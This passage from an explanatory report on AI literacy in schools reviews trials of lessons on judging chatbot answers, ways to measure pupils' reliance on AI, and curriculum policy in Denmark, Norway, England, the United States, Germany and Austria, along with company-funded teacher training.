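This looks more like lesson B. The workshop pupils were clearly more cautious about the incomplete prompts, but not about the complete ones. The difference in follow-up questions was large (d = 0.80). When judging whether the chatbot's answers were correct, the workshop pupils also took more account of whether the prompt had been complete.

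The improvement in marks was small. A randomly chosen workshop pupil would have a higher mark than a randomly chosen pupil from the other group about 62% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% if the workshop had no effect.

This may not be discernment. Clerc and colleagues used d′ to measure how well pupils told complete prompts from incomplete ones. It was 0.53 in the workshop group and 0.28 in the other, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. They suggest that the workshop mainly helped pupils act on doubts they already had. The follow-up questions support this, and it would still be a worthwhile result.

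The researchers didn't save the conversations, to protect the pupils' privacy, so they couldn't check each answer that a pupil had judged. They did check separately that incomplete prompts usually led to poor answers. Poor answers in this study were often just too general. A pupil who notices that an answer doesn't fit her question may still believe a precise, well-written answer that is false. Clerc and colleagues say the workshop didn't cover checking facts against other sources or deciding when not to use AI.

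The school assigned whole classes to the workshop according to their timetables, so one group may have been better at science to begin with. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test. If they were weaker or less interested, their absence would make the workshop look more effective than it was.

The comparison suggests that practice works and reading doesn't, but the two trials also differed in the pupils' ages, the subject and what counted as success. To compare the two methods fairly, researchers would have to give some pupils a text and others a workshop, then test them all on the same answers. They would also need harder questions or deliberately planted errors, because current models make far fewer mistakes on work at this level than the models used in the trials. The French pupils mostly used GPT-4o mini and the Estonian puzzles came with answers from GPT-4o, both models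 from 2024.

### Which measures could tell the lessons apart?

Most published measures of AI literacy couldn't distinguish lesson A from lesson B:

| Measure | What it records | Could it tell A from B? |
|---|---|---|
| Trust questionnaire | How much pupils say they trust AI | No, because stated trust could fall after either |
| DAILy concept test | Knowledge of how AI works | No, because pupils don't judge any AI answers |
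| Total score on a quiz with equal numbers of right and wrong items | Good decisions | Yes, but A would look the same as no lesson |
| Over-reliance alone | Wrong answers accepted | Hardly, since both lessons reduce it |
| Over-reliance and under-reliance, as in Puppart and Aru's trial | Wrong answers accepted and right answers rejected | Yes |
| d′, as Clerc and colleagues used it | How well pupils tell complete prompts from incomplete ones | Only if researchers apply it to answers instead of prompts |

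The third row also applies to the deepfake quiz at MIT. An unchanged average score could mean that the lesson had no effect, or that pupils became more suspicious of all pictures and so caught more fakes but wrongly rejected more real ones. Williams and colleagues report only the average, so readers cannot tell which happened.

*Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024) describes another suitable measure, "Appropriateness of Reliance". It gives people one score for relying on AI when they should and another for relying on themselves when they should. In the usual version, a person answers a question, sees the AI's advice and then answers again. A pupil who switches from a right answer to a wrong one has relied on the AI too much, while one who keeps a wrong answer despite good advice has relied on it too little. This takes longer than asking pupils only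 to accept or reject the advice, but it also shows what they could do without help.

Even the best of these measures cover only whether students decide to follow advice. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) classifies 315 conversations in which students used ChatGPT during a quiz. In the most common outcome, which occurred in 66 conversations, the AI gave correct guidance and the student followed it but still got the answer wrong. These conversations would have counted as successes if researchers had recorded only whether students accepted good advice.

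Questionnaires remain popular because they are cheap and quick. Day of AI Australia, part of a programme that MIT started, runs one-off workshops for secondary schools. *AI Literacy, Safety Awareness, and STEM Career Aspirations of Australian Secondary Students* (2026) evaluated the workshops at three state schools, using questionnaires that pupils answered before and afterwards about their knowledge and confidence. Pupils who report more confidence may have learned a lot or may now overrate themselves.

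In the French trial, pupils' answers to a questionnaire about AI were almost uncorrelated with their marks (r = 0.01). Interviews with Chinese middle-school pupils in *Exploring Teenagers' Trust in AI Chatbots* (2025) offer one possible reason. Most of the pupils thought they understood AI fairly well, based on rather superficial contact with it. Many also blamed their own prompts when a chatbot got something wrong. Teaching pupils to improve their prompts could strengthen that habit, since a better prompt sometimes helps but can also just produce a more detailed mistake.

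### What researchers have not measured

*When AI Is—and Is Not—Needed* (2026) notes that reviews of AI teaching in schools have found more research on applications and attitudes than on whether pupils understand how AI works or can evaluate it. Research on the wider aims of computational empowerment is even scarcer. In the collection by Sharma and colleagues, Yu-Yu Liu, Christian Dindler and Ole Sejer Iversen call the assessment of computational empowerment "a significant gap". Drawing on reviews by Maarten Van Mechelen and colleagues from 2021 and 2023, they attribute the gap partly to teachers' small role in the research. A 2025 review of critical AI literacy by Annemiek Veldhuis and three colleagues was a scoping review, which maps what researchers have tried and isn't designed to settle which lessons work best.

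Liu, Dindler and Iversen want teachers to assess pupils through classroom dialogue, which Danish teachers have begun to try. They also tested a version of Datafy, the music recommendation tool, with 40 primary pupils. Tasks that called for long written answers didn't necessarily make the pupils think harder, but features that started a discussion did. A written test may therefore underrate pupils who can criticise a system well aloud. Discussion is also an imperfect test, because one articulate pupil can make a whole group look thoughtful.

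None of the three controlled studies tested whether pupils could find unfair treatment in a working system. DAILy pupils practised looking for bias in their own models and in everyday tools, but the test afterwards used multiple-choice questions about AI concepts, which didn't measure whether they could notice, for example, that a wristband fails left-handed people. The teenage auditors in Pennsylvania did examine faulty classifiers before and after their workshop, but there was no comparison group. A trial could give pupils sets of results from an essay-marking program for two groups of pupils, some with a real gap between the groups and some with only a chance difference. The researchers would have to count false alarms as well as the real gaps that pupils found, because a pupil who sees bias in every set isn't distinguishing real gaps from chance differences.

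The studies also tested pupils too soon to show whether the effects last. The French pupils took their test two days after the workshop, and the Estonian pupils took theirs minutes after reading. Zhang and her colleagues measured only the immediate effects of DAILy and recommend a later test. Nobody has yet reported whether any of these pupils still checked a chatbot's answers the following term.

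## Schools and governments: from Danish pilots to official curricula

Researchers can pick a willing class and stay to help, but a government has to plan for every school, including those without a keen teacher or computing specialist. Denmark has spent more than a decade trying to bring computational empowerment into ordinary schools. Other governments are now adding lessons on AI's limits and harms to their plans, although few controlled studies show what such lessons achieve.

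### FabLab@School and its five types of pupil

FabLab@School, the project behind the original proposal, ran from 2013 to 2017. Researchers surveyed 1,150 pupils at the start and 450 at the end, and included control schools. They found five types of pupil. Only a small group became "design competent", although the project had brought researchers, new machines and a structured design process into schools.

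Sorting pupils into types was a sensible way to report the results, because an average can hide how unevenly pupils benefit from a project. If a tenth of pupils learn a great deal and the rest learn nothing, the average still rises, and a ministry might pay for the same lessons everywhere on that basis.

The control schools also give the survey an advantage over most later research on AI lessons. Children's experience of technology changed a lot in those four years, whether or not their school had a 3D printer, and only a comparison can separate that change from the effect of the project. But the final survey covered only 450 pupils, far fewer than the first. If 5% of them were design competent, that would be about 22 pupils, too few to work out reliably what made them different, such as better teachers or a liking for building things at home.

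### A separate subject or part of every subject?

Danish politicians acted before the project had finished. Hachmann (2023), in *Computationel Literacy in Schools*, describes a 2016 government strategy that aimed for future generations to become skilled users of IT by understanding, developing and analysing it. Schools then tried out a new subject, technology comprehension, which included digital empowerment, in a four-year pilot programme from 2018 to 2021. Hachmann's English name for the subject is "computational empowerment", which shows how closely the policy followed the research.

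The trial took place at 46 schools. Some taught technology comprehension as a separate subject, while others worked it into existing ones such as Danish and maths. The schools tested 110 "prototype courses", in which pupils analysed technologies, programmed, or made things with digital fabrication.

The Danish term for digital empowerment, *digital myndiggørelse*, comes from the word for being legally of age. In *Digital myndiggørelse fra Kant over Dewey til teknologiforståelse i folkeskolen* (2019), Fibiger, Hjorth and colleagues trace the idea to the philosopher Immanuel Kant, who described immaturity as the inability to use one's own understanding without somebody else's guidance. They also compare the Danish plans with the Barefoot project in England and CSforAll in the United States, which mainly concerned programming and computer science.

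Kant also saw a paradox in education, because adults have to compel children before they can think for themselves. A compulsory subject in empowerment has the same problem. The ministry sets the aims and the teacher sets the task, yet the pupil is supposed to form her own view. Fibiger and his co-authors draw on the Brazilian educator Paulo Freire, who wanted teachers to explore problems with their pupils instead of delivering facts. They say a slide presentation about technology won't do. This is reasonable, but lessons without a known outcome are harder to write into a curriculum and to test.

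Fibiger and colleagues also argue that empowerment belongs in every subject and across subjects. A good practical reason for this is that lessons like those with the Engine Room don't need extra hours in the timetable.

However, Denmark has tried something similar before. Hachmann recounts that Denmark made teaching about computers compulsory in all school subjects in 1990. Programming then disappeared from lessons. Pupils learned to use word processors and spreadsheets and to find information, and in the mid-1990s they could take a "Junior Computer Driver License". The same could easily happen with AI. If every subject teacher has to cover AI and nobody has special responsibility for it, teachers may just use it for their ordinary lessons and count that as teaching about it.

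Hachmann mainly criticises Danish writing on the subject for paying too little attention to the tools pupils use. Scratch, a programming language for children, shows a variable's current value on the screen, so pupils can see something that often confuses beginners, but it hides the text-based code underneath. The choice of tool matters at least as much for AI. K-nearest neighbours keeps its training examples, but a neural network doesn't. If a curriculum only asks pupils to "understand how AI learns", two classes could therefore learn opposite things about whether AI keeps its examples, each correct for the system they used.

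When the trial ended, Denmark didn't make technology comprehension a separate compulsory subject. In its 2023 digital strategy, the government planned to bring it into existing subjects and offer it as an elective for older pupils, so the experience of the 1990s is relevant again.

### Denmark and Norway hold back generative AI

Denmark's most recent decision was to issue national guidelines on generative AI in primary and lower secondary schools, which the education ministry published on 25 November 2026. Jyllands-Posten's *Minister* (2026) reports that the guidelines advise schools to teach without generative AI in most cases, but don't ban it. Pupils should start using it for schoolwork in grade 7 at the earliest, when they are about 13, and only where it helps them learn the subject. They should learn about the technology earlier, from grades 4 to 6.

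The education minister, Magnus Heunicke, said that children have to learn to read, write, do arithmetic and solve problems without help from chatbots. This is a narrower aim than computational empowerment. A pupil who writes every essay herself does not depend on a chatbot, but she may know nothing about who built it or whom it treats unfairly.

Many pupils were already using AI when the guidelines arrived. In the ministry's survey, 44% of pupils in grades 6 and 8 used it for schoolwork, in lessons or at home. Of these, 70% used it to have something explained, 68% to get ideas, and 23% (about one in ten of all pupils surveyed) to get an answer without solving the problem themselves. Among grade 8 teachers, 84% worried that some pupils cheat with AI. One in five grade 4 teachers used generative AI with their pupils, and only 29% of school heads said their school had common guidelines.

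Pupils can learn about a chatbot without using it, up to a point. A fifth-grade class can write sentences with dice and tallies, or look for stereotypes in pictures the teacher saved beforehand. The French workshop that let pupils practise on real chatbots was for ages 13 to 15, roughly the ages at which the Danish guidelines allow careful use. So the guidelines allow most of the methods researchers have tried, as long as schools don't take "without generative AI" to mean they needn't mention it.

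Norway made a similar choice in June 2026. Digi.no's *Klar beskjed fra regjeringen* reports that the government asked for national recommendations against AI in primary school and for cautious use in lower secondary. In upper secondary, pupils should learn to use AI appropriately to prepare for further study and work. Pupils who need AI tools for particular reasons can keep them. Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre cited falling results and the danger that pupils skip important steps in learning. Both governments are concerned first with what AI might do to children's basic skills. This was also close to the most common worry among the American teenagers who expected AI to harm society.

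Danish school policy is still changing. Two days before the guidelines came out, the government gathered 2,000 teachers, pupils, school heads and others to collect ideas for three-party talks about the country's schools, according to *Lærer Mia havde ikke store forventninger, da hun kørte til regeringens stormøde* (Bjerril, 2026).

### What teachers need, and how long it takes

Even a well-written curriculum depends on teachers who can turn it into lessons. DORIT, the Danish model for investigating technology, gives them a way to structure lessons around critical inquiry. For example, a sixth-grade class might investigate the school's homework platform by finding out what data it collects, asking teachers and parents how they use it, and deciding whether a different design would be better for pupils. Dindler and colleagues interviewed the 18 teachers who had designed lessons with them.

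A teacher who has helped to design a lesson knows why each task is there, so she can shorten one when time is short or replace an app her pupils don't know. But Denmark has more than a thousand public schools, and most of their teachers would get the finished plans without having worked on them. They might skip the closing discussion because it looks optional. The DORIT study doesn't show how well the model works for a teacher who downloads it with little time to prepare.

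Lack of lesson time is another problem. In a study of a related model called KIMDORIT, pupils struggled to reflect critically on technology without some technical understanding, and there was rarely enough time to teach it. The Danish students who designed the exercise app had the same difficulty when they tried to work out who would be responsible for an injury.

The American course, DAILy, takes 30 hours, so teaching it in one 45-minute lesson a week would take 40 weeks, a full school year.

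In 2023, Barbara Göbl of the University of Vienna and colleagues examined how computational empowerment fits into formal schooling. In her 2026 paper with Petra Weixelbraun, she also counts short lessons among the obstacles. Better training wouldn't remove this obstacle, because a well-prepared teacher with three lessons still has to leave out most of what she has learned.

She might do best to teach one technical idea thoroughly and ask one social question that depends on it. Once a class understands that a classifier learns from examples, for instance, it can ask whose examples are missing. Briefly covering bias, privacy, deepfakes, copyright and energy use would include more of an official list, but pupils would be unlikely to learn enough about any one topic to debate it with each other. No study has compared these two ways of using three lessons, though such a study would cost little.

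### What the international frameworks ask of pupils

Two international frameworks propose what pupils should know about AI. UNESCO, the United Nations education agency, published its *AI competency framework for students* in 2024. It has 12 competencies in four areas: a human-centred mindset, the ethics of AI, techniques and applications, and the design of AI systems. Each area has three levels, called "understand", "apply" and "create".

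The European Commission and the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, developed the other framework with support from Code.org, an American nonprofit that promotes computer science in schools. Their May 2025 review draft lists 22 competences for primary and secondary pupils, grouped into engaging with AI, creating with AI, managing AI and designing AI.

| Topic | UNESCO (2024) | Commission and OECD draft (2025) |
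|---|---|---|
| AI's mistakes | Part of learning the foundations and using AI responsibly | Judge whether to accept, revise or reject an output |
| Harm to other people | Ethics is one of the four areas, from personal values to "ethics by design" | Explain how AI can amplify social biases; describe its use of energy and natural resources |
| Not using AI | Ask whether AI is right for a problem before designing a system | Decide whether to use AI, depending on the task |
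| Public life | Citizenship in the age of AI, at the highest level | Describe how AI could support a solution to a community problem |

Both frameworks cover limits and harms, so neither reduces AI literacy to skill with chatbots. They differ most in the last row. UNESCO expects advanced pupils to think about AI as citizens, while the Commission and OECD draft has pupils consider how AI could help with a community's problem. The second exercise could lead to technosolutionism because it encourages the class to look for a use for AI. The class with the lonely pupils would probably end up with an app again. A good teacher could avoid this by also using the competence about when not to use AI, but the draft does not require her to combine the two.

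The Commission and OECD draft has a useful item on AI's mistakes, which asks pupils to decide whether to accept, revise or reject an AI's answer. A teacher can observe and count these decisions, so she could test pupils on a mix of right and wrong answers and see who distrusts AI in general as well as who trusts it too much. Many other items in both frameworks are much harder to check, because a pupil can "explain" or "describe" something by repeating a memorised sentence.

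Neither framework is binding. A ministry can publish one without changing the timetable, or adopt only the items that take the least time. The OECD has more influence through PISA, its international test of 15-year-olds, because governments care about their rankings. PISA 2029 will include an assessment of "media and artificial intelligence literacy", in which pupils work in a simulated environment with tools such as websites, social media and generative AI.

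This would be the largest test so far of what pupils do with AI's output, and it could be a big improvement on asking them how much they trust it. Its value will depend partly on how often the simulated AI is right. If most of the AI's answers contain errors, a pupil who distrusts everything will score well, and countries will have a reason to teach distrust. The designers also have to choose the simulated tools well before the test, so pupils may face an AI that makes mistakes no current system would make.

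PISA will not show which lessons work either. If pupils in one country do better than those in another, the reason could be their AI lessons, their reading ability or how much they use chatbots at home. The results will come out in 2030 at the earliest, too late to inform the curricula that many governments will have finished by then.

### England's new curriculum

In England, a minister promised in a written parliamentary answer that the new computing curriculum would include AI and "issues like bias in technology" (Gould, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). In February 2026, Computing at School announced that the education department had asked BCS, the professional body for IT, to lead the drafting (*New computing curriculum will teach AI awareness and digital literacy*, 2026). An independent review had found the existing computing curriculum too narrow and called for a stronger foundation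 in data and AI.

The government published its draft of the whole national curriculum on 30 November 2026. The Department for Education's *Education for all* (2026) invites comments until 7 February 2027. The final version should follow in summer 2027, and schools should start teaching it in September 2028, almost three years after the minister's promise. A child who starts Year 1 that month could follow this curriculum until she finishes compulsory schooling in 2039, and a list of AI's current faults would be little use to her by then.

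Instead of giving such a list, the Department for Education's *Major National Curriculum overhaul* (2026) says that pupils will start with misleading content in primary school and move on to bias in secondary school. They will learn how algorithms and AI-generated content shape the information they see. Schools will teach this in several subjects, including English, computing and citizenship, and citizenship will become compulsory from primary school. A new computing GCSE, an exam course that pupils usually start at 14, will combine programming and computer science with practical skills in data, AI and making digital products. *AI to become GCSE subject under national curriculum overhaul* (Woollacott, 2026) adds that further vocational GCSEs will probably cover data and AI.

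This is a serious attempt to reach everyone, since no pupil will have to choose computing to learn about misinformation. But the announcement mostly covers how AI affects what pupils read and watch. Karim wants schools to teach about the decisions software makes about pupils, which is a different topic. It would fit naturally in citizenship lessons, and teachers can ask for this in the consultation.

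The plan also partly separates criticism of AI from technical knowledge. Every pupil will learn about bias, but the most detailed work on data and AI will probably be in the GCSE, which only some pupils take. Tes' *AI may repel students from taking GCSE computing, exam board boss warns* (2026) reports that entries fell that August. If the KIMDORIT pupils are typical, those who drop computing at 14 may find it hard to develop their criticism much further. Whether this matters depends on how well the compulsory lessons before that age cover training data and testing.

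In the Raspberry Pi Foundation's *What students and teachers in England want from a computing curriculum*, teachers stress that pupils should understand how AI systems work, including their training data, limitations, bias and ethical implications. But they don't want to drop programming or algorithms to make room. That is understandable, but teachers would have to cover more material in the same lessons, so curriculum designers would still have to choose between topics that teachers consider important.

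Teacher training has started before the content is final. The National Centre for Computing Education's course *Preparing for KS4 computing* introduces teachers of 14- to 16-year-olds to the expected changes. Its topics include generative AI, digital literacy and cyber security. Starting early is sensible because teachers need time, but some of them will prepare for a draft that could still change.

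### Guidance in the United States, and new plans in Germany and Austria

The United States has no national curriculum. By August 2026, 37 of the 50 states had issued guidance on AI for schools, but a state can advise schools on cheating, data protection and which products to buy without any pupil learning why a classifier fails. Ohio went further and required every school district to adopt an AI policy by July 2026, though a district can comply even if its pupils never read the policy.

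Schools seem to be doing much better if you count states with guidance than if you ask pupils. Only about a quarter of the teenagers in Common Sense Media's spring survey remembered a class discussion of how to tell whether information from AI is accurate.

Local freedom lets a district try something new quickly. Charleston could show pupils a chatbot's invented sources without waiting for a national consultation, while English schools will wait until 2028 for their new curriculum. But a pupil in the next district may get nothing. This is a serious problem for the democratic argument, which relies on school because it reaches nearly everyone.

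Germany and Austria are also moving towards common requirements. News4teachers' *Pflichtaufgabe für Schulen* (2026) reports that pupils in Germany are to learn both to use AI and to check its results critically. Miller-Aichholz's *Die Regierung setzt Künstliche Intelligenz auf den Lehrplan* (2026) describes the Austrian government's decision to put AI on the school curriculum. She argues that children who grow up with AI still have to learn to handle it critically, and that they also need the abilities that set people apart from machines. Checking results is a good start, but it mostly protects the person using the AI.

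### The companies that train the teachers

Governments have promised these lessons faster than they have trained teachers to give them, and AI companies are helping to pay for the training. In the largest example, the American Federation of Teachers, a union, announced a national academy for AI training in July 2025 with $23 million from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. The academy aims to reach 400,000 teachers in five years. That is about $58 per teacher, which might pay for a short course but not for the kind of year that five American teachers spent with researchers developing lessons on auditing.

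The union's involvement gives teachers some say in what the academy offers. The Norwegian metalworkers' union also decided what its members should learn about computers, but it didn't take money for the training from the companies that sold the computers.

The links in England are less direct. The education department has appointed the Raspberry Pi Foundation, a charity, to draft the content of a possible qualification in data science and AI for students over 16. In *A new qualification in data science and AI for students in England?*, the foundation says such a course must go beyond using tools and should cover bias, ethics and AI's effects on society. The foundation also developed Experience AI, a set of lessons for schools, with Google DeepMind. There is no sign that this partnership has weakened what the foundation wants to teach. The lessons cover bias in training data, and a company's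 engineers can explain its systems better than most outsiders.

Not all company material is advertising. Companies have good reason to teach pupils that chatbots make mistakes, since a user who checks an answer is less likely to blame the company if it is wrong. They have less reason to teach pupils to ask whether the company paid for its training data, or how to make a complaint that costs it money. A teacher trained only by companies might not notice that these questions are missing, because everything she has learned is true.

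Researchers can check for such gaps without visiting a classroom by doing a content analysis, in which they sort teaching materials by the tasks they contain. Luis Morales-Navarro and colleagues did this in 2022 with activities from the Hour of Code, Code.org's campaign of one-hour introductions to programming. Such activities deserve close attention because one can reach far more pupils than any of the workshops in the research. Code.org, whose donors include large technology companies, has since turned the campaign into an "Hour of AI".

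Two people could separately read each activity in a collection of AI teaching materials and record whether pupils use a system, explain how it works, look for its mistakes, consider who might be harmed, or decide whether anyone should use it. Comparing their notes would show whether the categories were clear enough. If 40 of 50 activities had pupils use a system and only two let them decide against it, a ministry could ask for more activities like those two before recommending the collection.

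The count would not measure what pupils learn, or include the good discussion a teacher can add to a poor activity. A question that pupils argue about for half an hour would also count the same as one at the bottom of a worksheet. But the count is quick and cheap enough to repeat every year, and ministries could apply it to their own materials as well as those from companies.
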